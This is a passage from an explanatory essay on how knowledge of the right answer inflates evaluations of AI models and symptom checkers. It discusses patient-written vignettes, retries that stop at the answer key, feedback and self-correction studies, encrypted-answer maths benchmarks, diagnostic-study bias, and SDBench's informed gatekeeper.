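Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, avoided this problem by using descriptions that patients wrote before they were diagnosed. They collected two weeks of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They drew posts at random until they had 45, with quotas to match the kinds of symptoms people enter into symptom checkers. They excluded anyone who had already seen a professional about their symptoms, and corrected only typing errors and units of measurement in the remaining posts.

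Two physicians then independently decided whether each person needed emergency care, non-emergency care or only self-care, and discussed any disagreements. Nobody involved had a confirmed diagnosis, so knowledge of one could not have influenced the descriptions.

If hindsight made the traditional vignettes easier, scores should have been lower on the patients' posts. Instead, they were the same or higher:

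| Who gave the advice | Traditional vignettes | Traditional vignettes, adjusted for urgency | Patients' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Symptom-checker apps | 48.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |

The middle column is calculated from the accuracy figures that Kopka and colleagues give for each level of urgency. The traditional set has 15 cases at each level. The published figures imply that the patients' posts included 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases.

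This difference explains almost all of the language models' improvement. The models usually advised people to see a doctor, so they correctly classified 95.3% of the non-emergencies among the posts but only 6.2% of the self-care cases. They therefore score higher on a set with more non-emergencies. If the traditional set had the same mix of cases as the posts, they would score about 67.0% on it, compared with 67.6% on the posts.

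The apps still did about 16 points better on the posts after this adjustment, but the two tests were run differently. Two students entered each post into the apps, and Kopka and colleagues counted a case as correct if either student got the right advice. The results for the traditional vignettes came from Schmieding and colleagues, who had used one research assistant about three years earlier. The second student's attempt, newer versions of the apps and the posts themselves could each have raised the scores.

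The choice of vignettes also changed which apps looked best. Drugs.com ranked first of twelve on the traditional vignettes and seventh on the posts. By contrast, the six AI agents that Zhu and colleagues tested ranked in nearly the same order whether they read summaries or arrival records, though the summaries raised their scores.

So these results show no sign that hindsight inflates triage scores, but they don't settle the question for diagnosis. A writer who knows that a patient has a stye can make the stye easy to recognize without making it easier to decide whether the patient should see a doctor. The physicians also based the correct answers on the same posts that the apps and models received, so there was no hidden disease to give away. The five language models dated from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

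Another experiment suggests that patients' language can make cases harder. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used a language model to retell medical exam questions as a patient might, checked that the facts stayed the same, and found that clinical language models were less accurate on the retold versions. But the retellings only imitated patients' language, and they kept the facts that the exam writers had chosen. Real patients may also leave out a decisive fact or add irrelevant ones.

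*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a newer method that creates vignettes from records of people who contacted Germany's on-call medical service. Each vignette is weighted by the number of similar contacts it represents, so common complaints can count for more without adding near-identical cases to the test. This could make the mix of cases more realistic, but it wouldn't supply a confirmed diagnosis for each patient.

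### The symptom checker that scored 91%

Cases that professionals got wrong seem like a particularly convincing test, because a tool that gets them right might have prevented harm. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) tested a Swedish symptom checker that follows fixed rules and is not a language model. They used such cases from reports to the Swedish health inspectorate about telephone triage that had harmed patients or could have done so. The symptom checker gave the right level of urgency in 91% of the trials the researchers counted.

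The researchers, some of whom worked at the digital triage software company Platform24, wrote the vignettes from these reports. They kept the original phrasing where they could and put some medical terms into everyday language. But healthcare professionals had written the reports after the triage had gone wrong, so they had reason to emphasize the symptoms that the telephone nurse should have noticed. Ilicki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the patients' exact words and could not tell how closely the vignettes matched the original calls.

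The researchers also left out cases with extremely atypical symptoms, such as a patient who called about a headache and turned out to be having a heart attack, because they reasoned that triage could not have prevented the harm. Recognizing such a case as atypical requires knowing the final diagnosis, and a nurse answering the telephone has to deal with these callers too.

The vignettes may also have made urgent cases easier to recognize. Seven physicians, who did not know where the cases came from, entered them into the symptom checker. If a vignette didn't describe how the symptoms began, they were told to assume a sudden onset, which can make a problem seem more urgent. Immediate care was the right answer in 294 of the 390 trials, so an app that always recommended it would have scored 75%.

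Three of the researchers decided the correct urgency level for each case, guided by Sweden's national triage protocol. The symptom checker's rules come from the same protocol, so the 91% mostly measures how well the software follows it. The figure is weak evidence about whether the protocol's advice would have protected the patients.

The way the researchers excluded trials could also have raised the score. They removed 35 trials because five vignettes were too vague, and another 58 because the physicians had left out symptoms or added new ones. They checked every wrong result for such mistakes more closely than the right results, so a physician's mistake was more likely to get a trial excluded if the symptom checker had given the wrong answer.

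If all 58 trials had missed the level set for the vignette, including them would have lowered the score to 79%. Ilicki and colleagues point out that the advice in the excluded trials was appropriate for the symptoms the physicians had entered. That is a fair defense of the software, but real patients also forget symptoms and misunderstand questions.

Even with perfect vignettes, a high score on these cases would not show that the symptom checker was better than the nurses. The researchers chose the cases because a nurse had got them wrong, so the nurses' score on them was zero by design. If nurses are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a second nurse would correctly handle 90% of the calls that the first got wrong, without being any better. A fair comparison would also include calls that the nurses got right. Ilicki and colleagues say that such a mixture would be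 ideal, but the inspectorate's register contained only the failures.

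## What happens when follow-up and retries depend on the right answer?

Even when the vignette is complete and in the patient's own words, an operator who knows the diagnosis can influence the result after the model's first answer. Suppose the model reads the Addison's case and answers "depression". The operator can write "Are you sure?" or open a new session, and can stop as soon as "Addison's disease" appears. This answer-dependent stopping raises scores even if the operator never mentions a symptom.

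Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting a diagnosis right each time it tries. If the operator allows up to three independent tries and stops at the first success, the model fails only when all three answers are wrong:

Score = 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 78%

The model is no better at diagnosis than it was before. A blind operator could also collect three answers, but wouldn't know which one to report, and picking one at random would give 40%. The effect depends on how often the model succeeds and how patient the operator is:

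| Chance of success on each try | Up to two tries | Up to three tries | Up to five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% |
| 70% | 91% | 97% | 99.8% |

In practice the gain from retries is usually smaller, because a model that gets a case wrong once will probably get it wrong again. A model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on half the cases and a 10% chance on the other half, it still averages 40% on a single try, but three tries bring it to 62% instead of the 78% it would reach with a 40% chance on every case.

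Retries help even more on multiple-choice questions, because each wrong answer eliminates an option. Someone who knows no medicine and guesses among five options will be right 20% of the time. If the operator tells them when they are wrong and they never repeat a guess, they reach 60% in three tries and 100% in five.

Allowing three tries is fair if the evaluator says so and gives doctors three tries too. The score then measures roughly the same thing as counting a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top three. Presenting 78% as the accuracy of an answer that a patient could act on is misleading, because a patient at home who gets three different answers has nobody to say which one is right.

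### Letting the answer key decide when to stop

In 2023, several groups reported that language models could correct their own reasoning when asked to review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. They tested the procedure with and without this help. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program checked each answer against the answer key and ended the process once the model was right. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself whether to keep it.

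| Model and test | One answer | Up to two reviews, answer key decides when to stop | Two reviews, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 appeared to correct a third of its mistakes in mathematics when evaluators used the answer key to choose which answers it had to reconsider. The model never saw the key, but because it reviewed only its wrong answers, it could not change right answers to wrong ones. Without the key, accuracy slipped to 75.1% after one review and 74.7% after two.

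The common-sense questions had five options, so guessing could explain some of the gain. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of these questions wrong at first. Picking at random among the four remaining options, twice if necessary, would have corrected half of those mistakes and brought the score to 87.9%. The actual score was 89.7%, so GPT-3.5's reviews did little better than guessing.

If we treat the answer key as an informed evaluator, score inflation for GPT-3.5 after two rounds was 9.6 percentage points on the mathematics questions and 47.9 on the common-sense questions. The second figure is so large mostly because the reviews cut accuracy almost in half without the key. A sensible blind evaluator wouldn't use such a procedure, so the 13.9-point gain over a single answer better measures what the key contributed. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models check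 their own work. But stopping at the right answer can still raise the score of any model that sometimes gets a case wrong.

Extra tries can also help without an answer key. In another experiment on the mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues asked a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5 each question several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one response to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. A patient, or an operator blind to the right answer, could do the same. But the method works only when the most common answer is right. If the model wrongly answers "depression" in six sessions out of nine, the vote will produce the same wrong answer.

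A follow-up can also raise the score by supplying information that the first prompt should have contained. In a writing task with set requirements, asking a model to revise its text appeared to raise its score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the revision prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revising lowered this to 75.1. Similarly, an operator who adds the patient's age or a test result in the second message may credit the model's reconsideration for an improvement that came from the new information.

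### The value of one "right" or "wrong"

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured what a model gains from learning only whether its answer was correct. Five models answered 709 four-option multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning. They then answered again, either after reviewing their first answer without feedback or after being told whether it was correct, but not which option was right.

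| Model | First answer | After review without feedback | After "correct" or "incorrect" | Share of wrong answers corrected after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 33.4% |

The feedback raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points over the unaided review for these four models. The fifth, DeepSeek-R1, was already right 94.8% of the time and gained only 1.1 points.

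Much of the benefit came from keeping the models from changing answers that were already right. After the feedback, they kept between 97% and 99.9% of their correct answers. Llama started with 22.4% of its answers wrong and corrected about a sixth of them, adding about 3.8 points. It gained 5.9 points over the unaided review, so at least 2 of those points must have come from leaving correct answers alone. That share is larger if Llama also corrected some mistakes during the unaided review. For GPT-4o, corrections could account for up to 6.6 points of its 7.4-point gain.

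The models were not very good at correcting their mistakes. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of them. GPT-4o did no better than that, and Mistral and Llama did much worse, often because they repeated an answer after being told it was wrong. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1, which corrected 41.3%, did better than guessing.

Tao and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, only without feedback. Accuracy fell slightly, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. It's therefore uncertain how much being told "right" or "wrong" would help current models, but GPT-5-mini could not have gained more than about 3 points on these questions. Hard medical cases would leave more room for improvement.

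People were better than models at using a second look. Paid annotators without special training improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average when they reviewed their answers without feedback. If doctors improve in the same way, a test that gives them and the model a second try without feedback might help the doctors more.

An operator who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers gives the model nearly the same feedback as in this experiment, because the timing of the question signals an error even though the wording is neutral. Asking after every answer would remove that signal, though the model might then change some correct diagnoses.

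A longer conversation can reveal much more than whether one answer was right. Each truthful yes or no can at best halve a list of possibilities, so ten could in principle single out one disease from 1,024. A real patient's replies also narrow the list, but that is fair because the patient is describing symptoms. Replies introduce evaluator hindsight when they depend on knowing the diagnosis, for example if an operator answers "Could it be hormonal?" with "You're getting warmer."

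### Who is steering the model?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described the general problem in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. His field is automated planning, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. Researchers often asked a language model for a plan, pointed out that the plan was wrong and asked for another. Kambhampati argued that the model was only guessing and that the person, who knew right solutions from wrong ones, was steering it, "even if they didn't set out to do so deliberately." He compared this to Clever Hans and credited any resulting accuracy entirely to the person.

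He proposed three questions about any test that uses repeated prompting:

- Does a person or a program write the follow-up prompts?
- Who certifies that the final answer is correct?
- Do the follow-ups add knowledge about the problem, or do they only urge the model to think harder?

Hindsight can enter a follow-up when a person writes it, when that same person decides whether the answer is good enough, and when it hints at the diagnosis. An operator who asks "And what about her skin?" in a case of Addison's disease does all three, since the question points to a symptom of the disease. A script that sends "Please review your answer" once in every case, with a doctor grading the final reply later, avoids all three.

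The experiments on feedback suggest a fourth question: do the follow-ups depend on the model being wrong? "Try again" seems harmless by Kambhampati's third question, but not by the fourth if the operator sends it only after mistakes.

Kambhampati preferred to have a separate program check each plan and send back the errors. In the block-stacking problems, such a program can confirm that every move is legal and that the blocks end up in the right order, without a known solution to compare the plan with. This feedback is fair because a user could run the same program on a new problem. Similarly, a software developer can run tests on code a model has written, and a doctor who suspects Addison's disease can measure the patient's cortisol. But nobody treating an undiagnosed patient can check the model's answer against the final diagnosis, so a test shouldn't give the model feedback based on that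 diagnosis.

More broadly, Kambhampati's column saw no compelling reason to believe that language models could reason or plan at all. Kambhampati thought they were retrieving approximate answers from their training data. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, developed this into the claim that such models can neither plan nor check their own plans. Their evidence was strong at the time. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in one comparison, solved 59.3% of 600 block-stacking problems, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. When GPT-4 criticized its own solutions to puzzles similar to map coloring, its results got worse because it sometimes rejected correct solutions.

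That conclusion is out of date, because AI systems have since proved mathematical results that nobody had known how to prove. The argument about steering still holds because it doesn't depend on what models can do. An evaluator can still give a model that reasons well help it didn't need, or give one that reasons badly enough help to look good.

### An unpublished discovery about viruses

Some scientists have tested AI on questions from their own unpublished research. This largely rules out training-data contamination, but the people who write the questions and judge the replies know the answers.

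The best-known example involves phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that contains its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Certain stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own shells but no tails. They should not be able to travel far, yet they appear in many species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London eventually worked out that the shells leave the cell without a tail and attach to tails from different phages outside it.

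Before publishing their finding, the team gave the puzzle to Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several programs built on the Gemini language model propose, debate and rank hypotheses. Its top-ranked suggestion, that cf-PICIs use the tails of different phages, matched the team's finding (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*).

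Hindsight affected the choice of question. In *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Costa said he had first asked the system about a different kind of gene transfer, whose starting mechanism had been unknown for 70 years. The hypotheses looked good but would have taken months to test, so the team switched to a question they could already answer. Penadés called it "the perfect system to test" because all the necessary facts were already in the literature and only had to be connected. The success is therefore weaker evidence of how the system would perform on problems where an important fact is still missing.

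It is less clear how much the researchers told the system. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as "only minimal background information." But according to a New Scientist article carried by Kowatek, *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, the input included the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails. That paper supplied half of the answer, the importance of tails, but not the other half, because the team then believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell.

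Anyone working on the puzzle in 2023 would probably have included the paper, so the researchers didn't necessarily supply it because of hindsight. Hindsight may have had a subtler effect by leading them to leave something out. Penadés said that for years they had wrongly assumed that whatever leaves an infected bacterium is a complete particle with a tail. A researcher who still believed this might have stated it as background, and the system might then have accepted it. Someone who knew it was false had no reason to mention it, just as the woman with Addison's disease no longer mentions her stressful job.

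Penadés said the team also gave the same input to other AI systems and none found the answer, which suggests that the input did not simply state it. But according to the New Scientist article, some of those systems failed even when the team gave them the paper describing the discovery. Systems that can't find an answer stated in a paper are unlikely to pick up a hint, so their failure does little to show that the input contained no hints.

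Retries and follow-up questions cannot explain the result, because the winning hypothesis was among the five that the system produced in its first round. The researchers questioned it further about how the particles could form, and Penadés said "the reply was crap." The two experts knew the mechanism, but their questions did not lead the system to the rest of it.

That also makes the grading look generous. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues write that the hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery." By Penadés's account, the system got the final picture right but missed many of the steps, including the release of shells without tails, which he considered the main surprise. Someone who knows the whole mechanism can easily read it into a sentence about "diverse phage tails". The system did make the connection that the team had missed for years, but it was given a well-chosen question and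 did not explain how the mechanism worked.

### A warm-up for a black-hole problem

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a test in which a follow-up played a larger part. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation for certain waves around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn every solution of the equation into another solution. He knew the answer from his own recent research, which the model could not access. GPT-5 Pro failed at first. In the follow-up, it worked through an easier version of the problem in flat space, where there is no black hole, and then found the right symmetries for the black hole.

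The easier problem, set in flat space, was a very good hint. *Why there is no Love in black holes* (2025), the paper on the original result, explains that the symmetries first came out of a long and tedious calculation with specialized software. A simpler route appeared only in retrospect. The right change of coordinates gives the black-hole equation exactly the same form as the flat-space one, so every solution of the easier problem becomes a solution of the harder one. A physicist who knew this would also know that flat space was an unusually useful place to start.

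A colleague who had never seen the answer might still have suggested the same warm-up, since physicists routinely try a simpler case first. The model also had to find the right change of coordinates, which the flat-space symmetries don't reveal. It might have solved the hard problem on a second attempt without the warm-up, so comparing its attempts before and after doesn't show how much the hint contributed.

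To find out, researchers could show the failed attempt to several physicists who don't know the result and ask each for one suggestion. If most of them proposed flat space, the warm-up would count as ordinary expert guidance. If their suggestions varied widely and only flat space worked, the success would owe much more to Lupsasca's knowledge of the answer. Running the model on the hard problem many times with no warm-up would show how often it succeeds unaided.

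### Questions with encrypted answers

Mathematicians have found a way to keep most of the people involved blind to the answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, at first releasing the answers only in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions with an AI system for about a week before the solutions appeared. Encryption stopped the mathematicians from changing their answers to suit what the AI systems produced, and stopped people outside the group from looking the answers up.

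This removed the kind of steering Kambhampati described. A mathematician who entered a question into a chatbot could tell it to try again, but could not compare its proof with the official one. But the organizers set no rules for how people should work on the questions and did not grade the results. An expert user could still spot a mistake in a proof and point the model towards a better method. Such help comes from expertise rather than hindsight, but it makes the AI's own contribution hard to measure.

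The organizers used this experience to design a stricter test. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) evaluated OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that direct publicly available models. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), working mathematicians contributed ten new problems whose solutions had never appeared online, the systems ran under controlled conditions, and expert referees assessed each proof's correctness and writing quality.

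Graders' knowledge of the answer is less of a problem for proofs than for diagnoses, because a referee can check a proof step by step, even if it looks nothing like the official solution. A diagnosis of Addison's disease, by contrast, is known to be correct only because tests on the patient confirmed it.

Some hindsight remains in the questions. The contributors had already solved them, so anyone attempting them knew that a solution existed and that mathematicians had found it with existing methods. A researcher facing an open problem lacks this information, so they may spend months trying to prove something false and have to decide when to give up. Contributors who knew the proof could also have phrased a question in a way that suited the proof, much as a doctor writing a vignette may choose details that fit the diagnosis. Encrypting the answers can't prevent this, because the contributors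 choose the wording before anyone else sees the question.

### Problems nobody had solved

Evaluators cannot give away the answer to a problem if nobody knows it. Costa's first question to the co-scientist had no known answer, but judging the system's hypotheses would have taken months of experiments. In mathematics, an expert can check a proof without experiments. If an AI system proves a statement that nobody had proved before, hindsight cannot explain its success.

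The people running the system may expect a particular answer, but if that answer is wrong, steering the system towards it would not produce a valid proof. They also can't use an answer key to decide when to stop. They can reject a flawed proof and ask for another, but anyone who can check proofs could do the same with a new problem.

People can still help a system with an unsolved problem by choosing a promising one, suggesting methods or finding gaps in a draft. This help affects how much credit the AI deserves, but it doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Solving such a problem is good evidence that a system can do something, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. One famous proof may come after hundreds of failures on other problems, and those failures rarely make the news. Calculating an accuracy rate requires someone to list all the problems in advance and report every attempt.

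In laboratory science, researchers can run a version of this test before anyone knows the answer. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues also asked the co-scientist for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, but had no earlier laboratory evidence for that use. Experts picked three of its suggestions, which the team then tested on cells. One, KIRA6, inhibited the growth of several types of leukemia cell. In the most sensitive type, it halved growth at about one-eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-cancerous cells. The experts' choice contributed to this result, but both that choice and the system's suggestions came before anyone knew how the cells would respond.

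The medical equivalent is to ask a model about a patient who doesn't have a diagnosis yet, and to save its answer. The evaluator then has to wait, because nobody can confirm a diagnosis just by reading it, and some patients never receive one.

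## How have clinical studies kept the diagnosis from the people and programs that run them?

Researchers who study diagnostic tests tried to keep the diagnosis hidden long before chatbots existed. A radiologist who reads the biopsy report before looking for a tumor on a scan may see one in a faint shadow that might otherwise have passed as normal. The scan then seems more accurate than it would be for a patient who hasn't had a biopsy. Researchers call this review bias. It also occurs when the doctor who settles the diagnosis has already seen the result of the test under study and leans towards agreeing with it.

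In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer and colleagues (1999) estimated the size of such effects from 184 studies of 218 tests. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For a test that is right 80% of the time in both groups, the ratio is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. The ratio was about 1.3 times as high when the person who settled the diagnosis knew the test result, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.9. A factor of 1.3 would raise the apparent accuracy of the 80% test to about 82%.

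The choice of patients mattered more than blinding. Studies that compared people known to be ill with a separate group of healthy people found ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinic patients, which would raise the 80% test to about 87%. Even a fully blinded test can therefore mislead if its patients differ from those seen in ordinary clinics.

Reviewers now judge such studies with QUADAS-2, a checklist from 2011 that covers patient selection, the test under study, the reference diagnosis, and the study's flow and timing. Reviewers use it to check whether the researchers interpreted the test without knowing the reference diagnosis, made the reference diagnosis without knowing the test result, and set any cut-off for a positive result in advance.

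An AI test could pass the first of these questions too easily, because nobody has told the model the diagnosis. But unlike a blood sample, a vignette contains only what its author chose to include. A reviewer who applies QUADAS-2 to an AI model therefore also needs to ask whether anyone who wrote or entered the case knew the diagnosis.

### Giving each job to a different doctor

Some researchers who test symptom checkers have divided the work among different doctors. This helps only if they also keep the diagnosis from the doctors who didn't write the case, because a doctor who receives a case with the diagnosis printed at the bottom knows the answer as well as whoever wrote it.

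Peven, Wickham and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, tested three chatbots made by Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app. Each chatbot looks for one condition, either endometriosis (tissue like the lining of the womb growing elsewhere), fibroids (benign growths in the womb) or polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal disorder). General practitioners wrote descriptions of 24 fictional patients for each condition. Some of these patients had a different condition, such as a urinary infection or thrush.

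Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, compared six apps on 400 vignettes drawn from medical websites and exam material. One of the apps was Avey, made by the researchers' own company. The two studies look similar in outline but differ in what they hid:

| Job | Reproductive-health study | Avey study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the vignettes | Five doctors, told which outcome to write | Three in-house doctors, informed |
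| Reviewing them | Other doctors, before the intended answer was removed | Seven outside doctors, informed |
| Setting the reference answer | Six new doctors, blind to the author's intended answer | The writers and reviewers |
| Entering the cases | Five new doctors, blind to the condition and the reference answer | Three doctors, one of whom had also reviewed the vignettes |
| Diagnosing for comparison | No separate group | Three new doctors, blind |

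Hammoud and colleagues describe hiding the diagnoses from the doctors who were compared with Avey, but they don't mention hiding them from the three who entered the cases. At least one of those three had already seen the diagnoses as a reviewer.

This matters because the apps sometimes asked questions that the vignettes didn't answer. Hammoud and colleagues chose physicians to enter the data partly because they expected physicians to answer such questions sensibly, in keeping with the vignette. If an app asks whether a tired, dizzy woman craves salt, and the vignette doesn't mention it, a physician who knows she has Addison's disease may sensibly answer yes.

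Nothing in the study indicates that this happened. If it did, all six apps could have benefited, though not necessarily equally, because they asked different questions. The comparison with doctors is more vulnerable to this problem, because the doctors had no informed colleague answering their questions. However, they saw the entire vignette at once, while an app had to ask for much of it. Avey did 10.2% better than the doctors, on average, at putting the main diagnosis first, while the doctors did 1.2% better on a measure that takes the whole list into account.

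Peven and colleagues left less to the doctors' judgment. Every author had filled in the same template, and the doctors entering the cases followed a fixed procedure when the vignette didn't answer a question:

1. If the template asked for the information and the author had left it out, they answered no.
2. If the template did not ask for it, they chose "I don't know" or a similar option.
3. If there was no such option, they answered no.
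4. If they could not answer no either, they chose the answer closest to normal.

These rules leave little room for a hunch about the diagnosis to affect the answers. But the first rule makes omissions matter more. The authors knew which outcome they were writing towards, and any symptom they forgot or thought irrelevant is treated as one the patient doesn't have.

The chatbots agreed with the reference answer in 20 of 24 cases for endometriosis, 20 for fibroids and 21 for polycystic ovary syndrome. With only 24 cases, a score of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 93%. The reference answer was the majority opinion of three doctors who had read the same vignette, so the scores measure agreement with doctors about a written description. They are much weaker evidence that the chatbots would shorten the 2 to 12 years that patients report waiting for a diagnosis of one of these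 conditions.

A doctor may also work out the reference answer when it is hidden. A general practitioner who types in a history of painful periods and pain between them may well think of endometriosis. Ilicki and colleagues, who also had physicians enter their cases, warn that physicians may picture a typical patient while doing so. In some studies, they add, a single person, often one of the researchers, entered all the symptoms; that person would be neither blind to the diagnosis nor separate from the study.

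### How much depends on who enters the case

Data entry might seem too mechanical for anyone's knowledge to matter. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, found that it isn't. They had people without medical training enter 114 vignettes into a symptom checker made by Healthily, the researchers' employer, under three sets of instructions. Three people worked under each set:

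| Instructions | Agreement on the top diagnosis (κ) | Vignettes on which all three got the same top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the main symptoms yourself | 0.49 | 36 of 114 |
| Use the main symptoms provided | 0.66 | 62 of 114 |
| Use them, and decline any symptom not in the vignette | 0.72 | 73 of 114 |

The statistic κ measures how much people agree beyond chance. It is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

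The three people who chose the main symptoms themselves all picked the same medical concepts in only 21 of the 114 vignettes. When they entered the same vignettes again about six months later, the app gave the same top diagnosis as before only about half the time.

Even under the strictest instructions, the app's accuracy was 43.9%, 50.9% or 57.0%, depending on who entered the cases. That is a spread of 13 percentage points with the same app, vignettes and rules. If a different person tests each of two apps, researchers could easily mistake a difference between the testers for a difference between the apps.

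The people entering the cases were blind to the real aims of the study, and Meczner and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of knowing the diagnosis. The spread came from ordinary mistakes, ambiguous vignettes and questions that the rules did not fit. For instance, the app required an answer about whether a cough was dry or productive when the vignette said only "cough". Choices like these give someone who knows the diagnosis many chances to influence the result without breaking any rule.

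Choosing among the entries afterwards could also raise the measured accuracy. Accuracy rose from an average of 50.6% to 63.2% when a vignette counted as correct if any of the three people got the right diagnosis. Kopka and colleagues used a similar rule for their two students.

Meczner and colleagues preferred to remove the mistakes by comparing every entry with the vignette, keeping only exact matches, and repeating any case that had none. Accuracy was then 56.1%. They recommend that the person making this comparison not know the expected diagnosis. That would avoid the problem in the Swedish telephone-triage study, whose researchers checked wrong results more closely than right ones.

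### A gatekeeper that holds the case file

A researcher can avoid much of this by removing the person who enters the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known attempt, Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. The team converted 304 consecutive clinicopathologic cases, published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises. Using consecutive cases kept the team from favoring those that made sense in retrospect, although the journal's editors had already chosen them for being difficult and instructive.

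Each exercise begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The model or doctor being tested can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and releases findings only on request. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", doesn't interpret results, and discloses a finding that would settle the diagnosis only if someone orders the exact test for it.

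This design blocks several ways hindsight could affect the results. No operator writes follow-up messages, so nobody can ask a leading question such as "And what about her skin?" The tested model must select the facts it needs, instead of receiving those that an author who knew the diagnosis considered relevant. It gives one diagnosis per case and chooses when to give it, so nobody can end or extend the case depending on its answer. The doctors who took the test did not learn whether their diagnoses were right either.

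In early trials, the designers unexpectedly found that the gatekeeper's replies could give clues to the diagnosis. Doctors and models often asked for details that the published case did not contain, and the gatekeeper replied "Not Available". A case report mostly describes the questions and tests that led to the diagnosis, so this reply suggests that the real doctors solved the case without the missing detail.

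An invented example shows how strong such a clue could be. Suppose 95% of case reports about Addison's disease give the patient's cortisol level, compared with 10% of reports about depression. The gatekeeper is then 18 times as likely to answer "Not Available" if the patient has depression (90% against 5%). If the gatekeeper does have a result, that alone multiplies the odds of Addison's relative to depression by 9.5, before anyone has read the number. A doctor in a clinic gets no such clue, because they can order the test whatever the diagnosis turns out to be.

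Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent realistic findings whenever the file had none. The findings had to be consistent with the rest of the case and were not marked as invented.

### What an informed gatekeeper can still give away

The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it makes up a finding. Suppose the model's question is about the palms of the woman with Addison's disease, which her file doesn't mention. A gatekeeper given the diagnosis might report darkened creases, because they are consistent with Addison's. One given only her tiredness and dizziness would probably report normal skin. The darkened creases would point to the diagnosis, even though nobody observed them in the patient.

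There is still a good reason to give the gatekeeper the diagnosis. Without it, the gatekeeper might invent a normal cortisol result for a patient with Addison's, and a model that correctly ruled out the disease from that result would be marked wrong. Test designers could generate the extra findings in advance and have doctors check them, but predicting every question would be hard.

The designers checked for leaks by asking physicians to review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, some real and some invented. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

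The reviewers found no leaks in 508 responses, so the true rate is probably below about 0.6%, if the responses were typical and the reviewers would have recognized a leak. The rate could be zero, but a rate of 0.6% would still put a leak in about 8% of cases, because doctors who took the test made about 14 requests per case.

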